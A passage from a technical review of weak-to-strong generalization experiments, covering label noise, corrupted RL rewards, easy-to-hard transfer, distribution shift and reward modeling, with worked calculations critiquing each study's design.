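In three of the four cases, the probe predicted the student's accuracy better than the loss did. This is some evidence that the readability of the relevant concept matters more than general language ability. But 11 of Pythia's 50 checkpoints come from its first 512 steps, when the model could hardly process English, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between untrained and trained models.

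The correlation may also follow from the design. Yao and colleagues describe the student as a linear head on a frozen model, so training changes only the final weighted sum. This student is a linear probe, and it differs from the probe used for measurement mainly in the source of its labels. If the frozen features don't separate good replies from bad ones, the student can't learn to do so, whatever labels it gets. The result would then show that a student needs usable features when it can't change them, which is true almost by definition.

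Elsewhere, however, the paper compares weak-to-strong training to non-linear probing that moves through the model's parameters, which sounds more like finetuning the whole model. If so, the result would be more informative, because the student could in principle build the features it lacked. But 250 updates is very little training for learning to read. A model that fails after 250 updates might succeed after a million, as the chess networks did starting from random weights.

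The checkpoint study is good evidence that, with a few thousand labels, a language model needs substantial pretraining before it can outperform a competent supervisor. It is much weaker evidence that the supervisor's errors prevent a less pretrained model from doing so. Both datasets also involve preferences, and Burns and colleagues found only small gains on that kind of task with ChatGPT's data. Yao and colleagues leave mathematics and code to future work.

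### Photographs without category names

Burns and colleagues froze the student in their ImageNet test and reported its ceiling. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that picks the right category for 56.6% of the photographs. The students were linear probes on two DINO models. DINO trains a network without labels by showing it different crops of the same photograph and adjusting it so that its outputs for those crops match. The researchers trained the probes on 40,000 photographs that AlexNet had labelled and tested them on another 10,000.

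| Frozen network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

DINO pretraining used no category labels, from ImageNet or any other classification task, so pretraining leakage cannot explain the gain. Burns and colleagues conclude that weak-to-strong generalization also works when the student's knowledge of the task is latent.

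But the students already had features that distinguish the categories. A linear probe can only weight features that the network already computes. The ceiling probe was trained on about 40 correctly labelled photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and it picked the right category 74.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. It could not have done this unless the network already placed most photographs of the same category close together.

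DINO's training encourages it to do so. Two crops of a photograph of a spaniel will usually both show part of the dog, so detecting ears and fur helps the network match them. DINO was trained on ImageNet pictures, which people had collected category by category, so the selection of pictures also reflected the categories even after the labels were removed.

The student therefore needed AlexNet's labels mostly to name existing groups. If AlexNet's mistakes had been random, about 23 of the 40 photographs in a typical group would have had the right name, and hardly any wrong name would have appeared more than once. A student that pooled the labels within each group should then have come close to its ceiling. The larger student recovered less than half the gap, which suggests that AlexNet's mistakes followed patterns the probe could reproduce, such as confusing similar breeds of dog.

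A closer test of an absent concept would use a network that had never processed a photograph of a dog. Even that network might distinguish some breeds using features learned from other animals, so researchers would have to measure its ceiling before drawing conclusions.

### Knowledge that only the supervisor had

A student may also start with some of the relevant knowledge and learn the rest from its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tries to separate these two sources. The experiments paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion parameters), for 12 pairs in total. The students came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, so their pretraining differed.

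For each pair, the researchers trained a ceiling model by finetuning the student's base model on the same correctly labelled examples used to train the supervisor, so any difference between the ceiling model and the supervisor had to come from their base models. The researchers then grouped the test items by which of these two models answered them correctly, and measured the student's accuracy on each group.

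The paper's averages also allow a rough estimate of how large the groups were. The supervisors were right on 79.2% of the items and the ceiling models on 86.3%, and at least one of the two was right on 89.2%. The supervisor alone must therefore have been right on about 89.2 − 86.3 = 2.9%, and the other shares follow in the same way:

| Who was right | Approximate share of items | Student's accuracy |
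|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 97% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 11% | 12% |

The paper argues that the 71.9% reflects elicitation and the 42.2% reflects knowledge from the supervisor. If so, elicited knowledge accounts for correct answers on about 7% of all items (10% × 0.72), and the supervisor's knowledge for about 1% (3% × 0.42). This gap is wider than the one between the two rates because the first group is about three times as large.

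Knowledge that only the supervisor had also cannot explain why a student outperforms it, because the supervisor already gets those items right and the student can at best match it. To outperform the supervisor, the student must be right where the supervisor is wrong, and most of its correct answers there were on items that the ceiling model could also answer. The students' advantage therefore came mainly from skills that they could also show after training on about 5,000 correct labels. Those skills were not necessarily all latent, because the correct labels may have taught the ceiling model something new.

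It is uncertain how much the supervisors passed on. When the researchers retrained models on a different random subset of the correct labels, about 11% of the predictions changed. They suggest that such chance changes explain most of the 12% accuracy on items that both models got wrong. But the 11% is a share of all predictions, and changes should be much more common among a model's mistakes. If retraining leaves overall accuracy the same, half of the changes must correct wrong answers. Those corrections amount to about 5.5% of all items, and the ceiling model is wrong on only 13.7%, so retraining alone might correct as many as 40% of its mistakes.

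The students were right far more often when the supervisor was right (42.2%) than when it was wrong (12%). This gap isn't necessarily evidence of transfer, because items that a small model can answer are probably easier or closer to the borderline, so a retrained ceiling model would do better on them too. It would be fairer to train a second ceiling model on correct labels for the student's own training items and score it on the same 3% of test items. Any student accuracy above that model's would be good evidence of transfer.

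The results for individual pairs also give only weak support for the transfer of knowledge from different pretraining data. If that were the main source of the gains, students should gain much more from supervisors outside their own family. The Gemma student got 45.2% of the supervisor-only items right with a Gemma supervisor and 46.2% to 50.2% with supervisors from other families. The Qwen student got 36.9% right with a Qwen supervisor and 34.9% to 44.2% with the others. The choice of student mattered at least as much as whether the families matched.

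Of the training items that only the supervisor got right, the students answered 59% correctly, compared with 56% of those that only the ceiling model got right. The supervisor's knowledge influenced the students while they were fitting its labels, but on new items they relied more on what their base models already supported.

The researchers left out some of the cases that matter most for absent skills. They dropped HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, because both weak and strong models often scored below 60%, not far above chance. They also removed three weaker supervisors after some students became less accurate than they were at the start. The averages therefore cover students that could do the task reasonably well, paired with supervisors good enough to help them.

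### Rewards in place of labels

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much pretraining matters when the student trains by reinforcement learning and the rewards are scarce or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the student produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones, rather than copying answers that someone else has supplied as labels.

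For each problem, the model writes eight solutions. A program compares each final answer with a stored answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes a solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two of the eight solutions match, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two matching solutions each have an advantage of about 1.7, and the other six each have about −0.6. If none match, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from.

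Rahman and colleagues chose three subjects that they expected pretraining to cover to different degrees. Mathematics is common in pretraining data, science is somewhat less common, and graph puzzles, such as finding the size of the largest island on a grid map, are rare. The researchers used models from the Qwen and Llama families. The general Qwen models had trained on 18 trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), and the Qwen-Math models on a further trillion tokens of mathematics.

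#### Eight training problems

In the first experiment, the rewards were correct but some models had only eight problems to train on. The gains on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, are in percentage points. They cover the period up to the point where the model had nearly reached its highest training reward:

| Model | Trained on 8 mathematics problems | Trained on 8 science problems |
|---|---|---|
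| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.8 | 7.3 |

The general Qwen model improved at mathematics as much from eight science problems as from eight mathematics problems. A larger Qwen-Math model gained 21 points on the same test after training on eight graph puzzles. A model cannot learn much mathematics from eight problems, especially when they are about another subject. Most of these gains must come from skills the models already had, or from simpler changes such as learning to present an answer in the form the checker accepts.

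The Llama model learned to get its eight mathematics problems right within 55 updates, while the two Qwen models took 170 and 302, but the Llama model gained less on new problems. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as memorization. They suggest that a model with relevant pretraining keeps improving for longer because it is finding methods that work on other problems.

The comparison between families is flawed because the Llama models had already been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests, while the researchers describe the Qwen models as base models or mathematics models. The Qwen models may simply have had more to gain from learning how to answer. The researchers treat the two families as stand-ins for weaker and stronger pretraining, and later test that interpretation by changing Llama's pretraining.

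#### Wrong answers in the answer key

Rahman and colleagues made the rewards unreliable by replacing the stored answer to some problems with the model's most common wrong answer. This is a more demanding test than using a random wrong answer. The model would almost never produce a random wrong number, so all eight solutions would get a reward of 0 and the problem would have no effect. But the model regularly gives its most common wrong answer, and training reinforces that answer each time.

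Most of these models trained on 2,048 problems:

| Problems with a wrong stored answer | Qwen on mathematics and science | Qwen on graph puzzles, Llama on mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | Mostly close to the result with correct answers | Mostly close to the result with correct answers |
| 50% | Still improves | Gets worse |
| 70% | Still improves | Gets worse |

Comparing subjects within the Qwen family is more informative than comparing Qwen with Llama, because the instruction tuning doesn't differ. Qwen models tolerated 70% wrong answers in subjects that pretraining covers well, but not on puzzles that it rarely covers. The subjects also differ in other ways, though, including problem difficulty and the range of possible wrong answers.

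A model could benefit even when most of its rewards are attached to wrong answers. This may be because problems with a correct stored answer repeatedly reward the same valid methods, while the model's most frequent mistakes may come from a different slip each time. Rewards would then accumulate for the valid methods but not for any particular slip, much as in the chess experiments.

Alternatively, the content of the reward may matter little for a model that already has the skill. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes produced gains as large as correct ones. Either way, the experiment shows robust learning where the skill was probably latent. It doesn't measure weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense, because it compares the student with its own starting point rather than with a supervisor that takes the same test.

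Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast at every corruption rate, so Llama learned wrong answers about as readily as right ones. For the other models, more corruption led to lower training rewards, which suggests that wrong answers were harder for them to fit.

#### Rewards the model gives itself

Rahman and colleagues then removed the stored answers. In one version, a solution was rewarded if its answer agreed with the majority of the model's own answers. In another, the reward was higher for answers the model was more certain of. Neither reward uses outside information about which answers are correct, so a lasting gain on new problems has to come from what the model can already do.

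With majority voting, only the Qwen model specialized in mathematics made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. The general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at science for a while, then collapsed as it learned to give the same output every time, which guarantees agreement. Rewarding certainty led to collapse in every setting.

Majority voting can work for the same reason as low temperatures in the chess experiments. It therefore needs a student whose most common answer is usually right, which nearly means the student already has the skill.

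### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues measured how varied each model's solutions were by having a language model group them by meaning. On mathematics, Llama's solutions remained more varied than Qwen's, even though Llama did worse on new problems.

They then had another language model judge each solution for faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning contains what is needed to justify the final answer. On mathematics, Llama's correct answers came with supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's. A model that has memorized that the answer to a problem is 12 will earn a reward for writing 12 after any argument. Such memorization would fit Llama's quick progress on its eight training problems.

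The measure works less well in the other two subjects. In science, all the models were about equally faithful, and on graph puzzles Llama was about as faithful as Qwen-Math. The researchers got a consistent ranking only when they combined the two measures into one, the variety of faithful solutions. This is plausible because a model with several valid approaches has more to build on. But they chose the combined measure after the simpler ones had failed to separate the models, and they had only three subjects to check it against. It also relies on a language model's judgements, which they verified by hand only on a small scale.

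### Adding the missing pretraining

The study's strongest evidence comes from varying one model's training before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been instruction-tuned, and trained some copies on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then finetuned every copy on the same 43,500 mathematics problems, teaching some to write only the final solution and others to write out long reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Finally, they trained all the copies with reinforcement learning under three kinds of weak supervision.

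| Training before reinforcement learning | Eight problems | 70% wrong answers | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's standard instruction tuning | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning | Modest gain | No real gain | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text, then solutions only | Little or no gain | Modest gain | Little or no gain |
| Mathematical text, then reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

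All the base copies had the same architecture and original pretraining, so differences between model families cannot explain these results. Extra pretraining on mathematics enabled a model that had failed under weak supervision to succeed, provided it had also learned to write out its reasoning. When 70% of the answers were wrong, training on reasoning was not enough without the extra mathematics. The copies trained on reasoning also gave more faithful solutions during reinforcement learning, which is consistent with the researchers' explanation.

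This is a cleaner test than a series of checkpoints because the added text was all about one subject. But 52 billion tokens of mathematics will improve a model in many ways, from arithmetic to notation, and the experiment doesn't separate these. Reasoning data also contains about four times as many tokens as the solutions alone. That difference is small compared with the 52 billion, though, and the copies given extra mathematics but only the solutions did poorly despite far more training.

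The repair also depended on good data. The added reasoning came with correct final answers, so Llama learned the skill, or much of it, under strong supervision before training on weak rewards began. The experiment shows that weak supervision can build on a skill a model already has, but it doesn't establish whether weak supervision could create the skill, perhaps with much more training.

### Problems the student never solves

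None of these experiments with rewards started from a skill that the model entirely lacked. Before training, Rahman and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 16 times and removed the problems it solved every time or not at all. The smaller models never solved the graph puzzles, so the researchers used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for those puzzles.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts is

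1 − (1 − p)^16

The chance of passing the filter is 81% for p = 10%, 15% for p = 1%, and less than 2% for p = 0.1%. The filter therefore removes nearly all problems that the model solves only once in a thousand attempts. Removing them makes sense for reinforcement learning, which learns nothing when every attempt fails, but these are also the problems on which a skill is most likely to be absent. A problem can also pass the filter when the model lacks the skill, because the size of an island is a small whole number that the model might guess correctly once in 16 attempts.

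*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studied how to train a model on problems it never solves, using a graph-search task in which the model must find a path through a network of branches. The model could not solve the hardest version, which had ten branches and paths of length ten. When the researchers mixed in versions with fewer branches and shorter paths, it learned to solve all of them, including the hardest. The researchers suggest that the easier versions taught the model reusable steps, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. It could then search over sequences of these steps, which are far fewer than the possible sequences of words.

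*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) instead began training with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. The usual reward required a program to pass every test, which none of the model's programs did at first. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test, but the model was improving. Switching to the stricter reward after this warm-up let the model learn to solve the problems completely. Partial credit is a somewhat faulty signal, since a program can earn most of it without being correct. When it was used throughout training, the model improved at first, but progress soon levelled off.

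Neither experiment studied a supervisor that makes mistakes. The chess networks and the students that learned facts about an invented world started with almost no knowledge and trained on faulty data, but that data came from many sources whose errors could cancel out. A brief search found no experiment in which a pretrained language model started with near-zero success at a reasoning skill and had to learn it from a single imperfect supervisor.

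Such a test would be much harder than either half of it. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. A model that is right half the time will find that 99% of its rewarded answers are correct. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will find that only

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%

of its rewarded answers are correct. If the wrong answers it accepts share a pattern, training will mostly reinforce that pattern. Easier problems could help by raising the model's success rate before it reaches the hard ones, which would require a supervisor that is reliable on easy problems and a student that can carry what it learns there over to harder ones.

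## Tests on harder or shifted data

If a student can apply what it learns from easy problems to hard ones, its supervisor only has to be reliable on the easy ones. Some researchers test this by training a student on easy cases and scoring it on harder cases of the same task. Others change the kind of input instead of the difficulty, training the supervisor on data from one source and having it label data from another.

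Both designs test the student on items that the supervisor can't label reliably, but the student may already know how to handle them. Pretraining text covers college physics as well as school physics, and large photograph collections include blurred images as well as sharp ones. A good score on hard or unfamiliar items may therefore reflect a skill the student already had. A bad score doesn't prove that the skill was absent either, because training on the supervisor's labels may have taught the student not to use it.

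### Chess puzzles

The chess experiments by Burns and colleagues include a clear example of testing on harder or shifted data. Each puzzle gave the moves of a game up to a critical position, and the model had to write the best next move. The supervisor and the student each trained on 50,000 puzzles.

The students had already learned a good deal of chess in pretraining. Their data included records of games, all by players rated 1800 or higher, though the moves played were not always the best ones. The chess networks trained from scratch, by contrast, had to learn even the rules from weak players' games.

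Despite this head start, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors, though it could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose.

Some students with very weak supervisors ended up less accurate than they were before any training on puzzles. A lack of skill cannot explain this, because these students could find more of the right moves before they saw the weak labels. PGR can hide such a loss. Suppose a model solves 30% of the puzzles before training and 25% after training on the labels of a supervisor that solves 20%. With a ceiling of 50%, PGR is 5/30 ≈ 0.17, which looks like a modest success.

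Because small gaps between supervisor and student worked better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping, which crosses a large gap in several smaller steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a third, which labelled puzzles for the largest. To see how this could help, suppose the four models have ceilings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and each student closes 40% of the gap between its supervisor and its own ceiling. The second model reaches 14%, the third about 20% and the largest about 28%, so the overall PGR is about 0.6.

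Bootstrapping improved the results, especially for the largest students, whose accuracy kept rising with size instead of levelling off. Only the smallest model had trained on correct answers, so any improvement the chain made on that model's labels must have come from the larger models' pretraining or inductive bias. In early experiments on the language tasks, where large gaps had not been a problem, bootstrapping helped only slightly.

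### Training on easy puzzles

Burns and colleagues also ran a version without label errors, in which they trained models on correctly labelled puzzles rated below a cutoff and tested them on harder ones. They varied the cutoff from 800 to 1300. The ratings come from Lichess, which treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle.

Training on easy puzzles raised average accuracy, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or slightly worse.

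Two puzzles in the paper suggest a possible reason. The answer to one, rated 695, is to take a rook with the queen, giving check, while the answer to the other, rated 2253, is a queen move that neither captures nor gives check. A model trained on thousands of easy puzzles may learn to look for captures and checks, which would help on most puzzles but mislead it on the hardest.

The result is weak evidence that the hard puzzles needed an absent skill. If puzzle and game ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 1800 would solve a puzzle rated 2000 with probability

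1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 0.24

and the pretraining data presumably also included games by much stronger players. A puzzle's rating also reflects the whole sequence of moves, while the model only had to find the first.

Language tasks don't come with such ratings, so Burns and colleagues made two substitutes. One defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that answered it correctly along with every larger model. If only the second of four models, in order of size, gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the size of the third. When the number of training items was held constant, including harder items generally raised accuracy, but large models trained only on easy items often did well too.

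The other substitute was a ranking by GPT-4, built from its judgments of which of two questions was easier, over many pairs. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of items generalized very well to the rest. The ranking may partly explain this result. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard, but the extra context can make them easier for a model, so some of the "hard" items may have been easy.

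### From school questions to college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found much better transfer in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They tested open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school science, high-school and college science, general knowledge and mathematics word problems. They separated easy items from hard ones in seven ways, including by school grade, expert ratings and number of reasoning steps.

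Their measure resembles PGR but replaces the weak supervisor with the untrained model:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test items. The "easy" and "hard" models were trained on correctly labelled easy or hard items, and the "untrained" model simply answered the questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. This held whether the researchers finetuned the model, trained a linear probe on it or put eight to ten examples in its prompt.

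The results for prompts are strong evidence that the skills were latent. One model did almost as well on college questions when prompted with ten third-grade science questions as when prompted with ten college questions, even though the third-grade questions contain no college chemistry. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge from pretraining regardless of how difficult that knowledge is.

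Several differences could explain why the chess models did worse:

- **What carries over.** School and college questions have the same format, and the model can get the facts from pretraining. Easy and hard chess puzzles may call for different kinds of move.
- **Written reasoning.** On the mathematics problems, models wrote out their steps, so a model shown only problems with two or three steps could chain more of them together to solve one with eight. The chess models had to write the move immediately.
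- **The size of the jump.** Hase and colleagues found signs that transfer weakens when the training and test items differ too much in difficulty. The chess test went from puzzles rated at most 1300 to puzzles rated above 2000.

The measures also differ. If a model scores 50% untrained, 53% after training on easy examples and 54% after training on hard ones, the easy examples recovered 75% of the gap but added only 3 points. A high percentage can mean that hard examples also helped little. The chess result would still count as a failure when measured by the percentage of the gap recovered, provided that training on hard puzzles helps at all.

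The comparisons above all rely on correct labels. In practice, a supervisor might label only the items it finds easy. Hase and colleagues show that this can work better than labeling hard items when hard items cost more to label or their labels contain more errors. Burns and colleagues tested a similar approach with weak labels, keeping only the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the supervisor was right about 60% of the time, but the benefit disappeared once its accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

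### When another feature is more salient

Easy examples don't determine which of several features the student should use on hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where a feature other than the truth was likely to stand out. They used Llama models that had only been pretrained.

In one dataset, the model had to identify which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor endorses the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. In other versions, they changed one solution's punctuation or tense.

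They tested easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels. One easy-to-hard method trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the mathematics solutions. An unlabelled method, contrast-consistent search, presents each claim twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False", and looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. That direction could represent either truth or agreement with the professor, and the method can't distinguish them, because changing "True" to "False" reverses both whether the claim is correct and whether the professor supports it.

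The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changes in punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and changes in tense by less than 2. The problems, solutions and model were the same throughout, so the loss is hard to attribute to missing mathematical skill. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Similarly, Burns and colleagues found that students copied the weak model's answer when it was in the prompt.

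A second dataset consisted of political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. All the methods predicted leaning when the prompt was about leaning, and nearly all still predicted leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned whether many of the statements are true. On comments from a news site, most methods predicted toxicity about as well as sexual content, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual content.

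The researchers also tried imbalanced training sets, such as sequences of computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe scored only 0.67. Another method reached 0.75 with that model when the training set was balanced, so the model represented more about malicious commands than the probe had found.

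In a third test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. Ideally, a method would score the opinions as neither true nor false. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but all of them scored the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics.

Combining methods or averaging many probes sometimes helped, but not reliably. The study did not include finetuning or weak-to-strong training, so it does not show how badly a salient false cue would affect students trained on weak labels.

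### Images unlike the supervisor's training data

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, did use weak labels. They repeated the ImageNet experiment with AlexNet as supervisor and a frozen DINO network as student, but AlexNet now had to label photographs that had gone through one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as added noise or blur. The students trained and were tested on photographs with the same corruption. These are some of the results for a standard AlexNet, with the students' accuracies worked out from the reported PGR:

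| Corruption | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| Changed brightness | 42.7% | 49.0% | 58.6% | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 37.7% | 39.1% | 53.0% | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.1% | 4.7% | 40.1% | −0.01 |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 8.9% | 30.9% | −0.09 |

With this AlexNet, students fell below their supervisor on 6 of the 19 corruptions. When the researchers reset AlexNet's final layer and retrained it, the number rose to 14. The paper's main figure of 11 comes from averaging the two versions. Even in the worst case, students fell less than 2 percentage points below their supervisor, but they recovered almost none of a gap that was often 20 to 35 points wide.

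The ceilings show that the students' features were still useful. On photographs with Gaussian noise, a student trained on correct labels picked the right one of 1,000 categories 40% of the time. The students failed because of AlexNet's labels, only 5% of which were correct. But if the wrong labels had been spread evenly over the other 999 categories, the right label would still have been about 50 times as common as any one wrong label. The students gained nothing, which suggests that AlexNet kept giving the same few wrong answers.

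Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy called RAVEN, which uses several supervisors. The student trains on a weighted average of their outputs:

target = θ₁ × (supervisor 1) + θ₂ × (supervisor 2) + …, with weights that sum to 1

1. The student first trains only on items where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights.
2. It then trains on all the items, while the weights shift towards the supervisors whose labels best match the student's own predictions.

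The supervisor with the highest weight was usually the most accurate, although the method never uses correct labels. This makes sense if the supervisors mostly agree when they are right, because the student then starts with good predictions and favours the supervisor whose predictions best match its own. The researchers assume something close to this in their theoretical argument. If all the supervisors make the same mistake, the student learns it in the first step and the weights cannot correct it.

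On the corrupted photographs, RAVEN reduced the number of cases where students fell below their supervisors from 14 to 2. It mostly prevented harm, though, as PGR stayed below 0.05 for 16 of the 19 corruptions. Jeon and colleagues also tested shifts that occur in real data, here with three supervisors:

| Shift | Supervisor | Ordinary student | RAVEN | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
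| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Product reviews by new reviewers (Llama) | 68.2% | 68.6% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 0.11 | 0.75 |

In image classification, RAVEN raised average PGR from 0.10 with the best alternative to 0.16, which the paper reports as a 55% improvement. The students remained far below their ceilings. The whole gap for reviews was only 4 points, so the result there looks much better than it is. In a test on preferences, supervisors that had learned which replies were more helpful had to judge which were more harmless. RAVEN raised PGR in this test from 0.22 to 0.59.

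### When the mix of cases changes

A shift can also change how common each type of item is without changing the items themselves. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. This shortcut fails on the minority group of animals against unusual backgrounds.

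In their mathematical model, the supervisor and the student can both represent the correct rule, so neither lacks the skill. The supervisor makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels, and its features mix up animals and backgrounds more than the student's do. Let ℓ be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, u its share of the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and t its share of the test data. If the student and supervisor represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and weak labels are unlimited, the theorems reduce to

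supervisor's error ∝ p + D × (t − ℓ)²

student's error ∝ 1 + D × (u − ℓ)²

where p is at least 2 and grows with the number of background features in the supervisor's representation, and D measures how different the two groups are.

With p = 2, D = 20, ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2 units. If the student's data has the supervisor's mix (u = 0.4), the student's error is 1. If only 10% of the student's data comes from the minority, its error is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8. The student then does worse than its supervisor, and adding more weak labels doesn't help. The supervisor's mistakes about backgrounds roughly cancel over the mix it was trained on but not over a different mix, where the student learns the remaining error as part of the rule.

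Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets. In one, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They trained only a final layer on top of pretrained networks. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students generally gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from skewed data, students gained on average if their data had the same skew, but the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. The supervisor and the test were the same in each comparison, so the shrinking gain means that the students became less accurate. Balancing a dataset is a standard way to keep models from relying on cues like the background, but here it gave the student more of the cases that the supervisor was likely to get wrong.

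Their remedy retrains the student on the weakly labelled items about which it is most confident, using a loss that tolerates wrong labels better:

loss = (1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log P. A label to which the student gives a probability of 1% then costs 4.6, compared with 0.99 at q = 1, so a single bad label has less influence. The method relies on the student's confident answers being mostly right, which is plausible for a latent skill but much less so for an absent one.

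Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and type of imbalance. The mean gain on each dataset was between 4% and 12% of the ordinary student's accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not report these gains as a share of the gap to a ceiling. When the supervisor's data was skewed and the student's was balanced, the selection also tended to drop minority items, making the mix of the student's data more like the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss without this selection and found it no better than the ordinary loss.

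## Reward modeling

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task, and students gained least at predicting which answers people prefer. Of the three, this task is the closest to how developers supervise chatbots. Raters compare two or more answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

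A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The reward model predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers either answer when their scores are equal, and a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer when it leads by one point. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the rater chose the answer with the higher score.

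In the weak-to-strong version, a small reward model learns from the raters' choices and then labels new pairs of answers to train a larger model, the student. The raters' choices count as the correct labels, so the student succeeds if it agrees with them more often than the small model does. Another group of raters might well have preferred different answers, so the correct labels may depend on who the raters are, unlike the best move in a chess position.

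### The ChatGPT results

Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size did not help, although it had helped with chess.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen every example once. Models usually overfit by memorizing the labels of repeated examples. Here no example had been repeated, so the student was probably learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that also applied to other pairs. Stopping each student at its most accurate point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points, but developers could not do this in practice because finding that point requires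 the correct labels.

Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by training the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers, without using the raters' preferences, before giving it any weak labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training. Combined with ideal early stopping, it brought PGR to 30–40%, about as high as in the chess and language tasks.

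The extra text may have leaked information about the preferences, although it included the answers that raters ranked worst and so did not contain the labels themselves. People or stronger models had written some of the answers, and a student that learns to predict such answers also learns what a good one tends to look like. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with answers from weaker models only.

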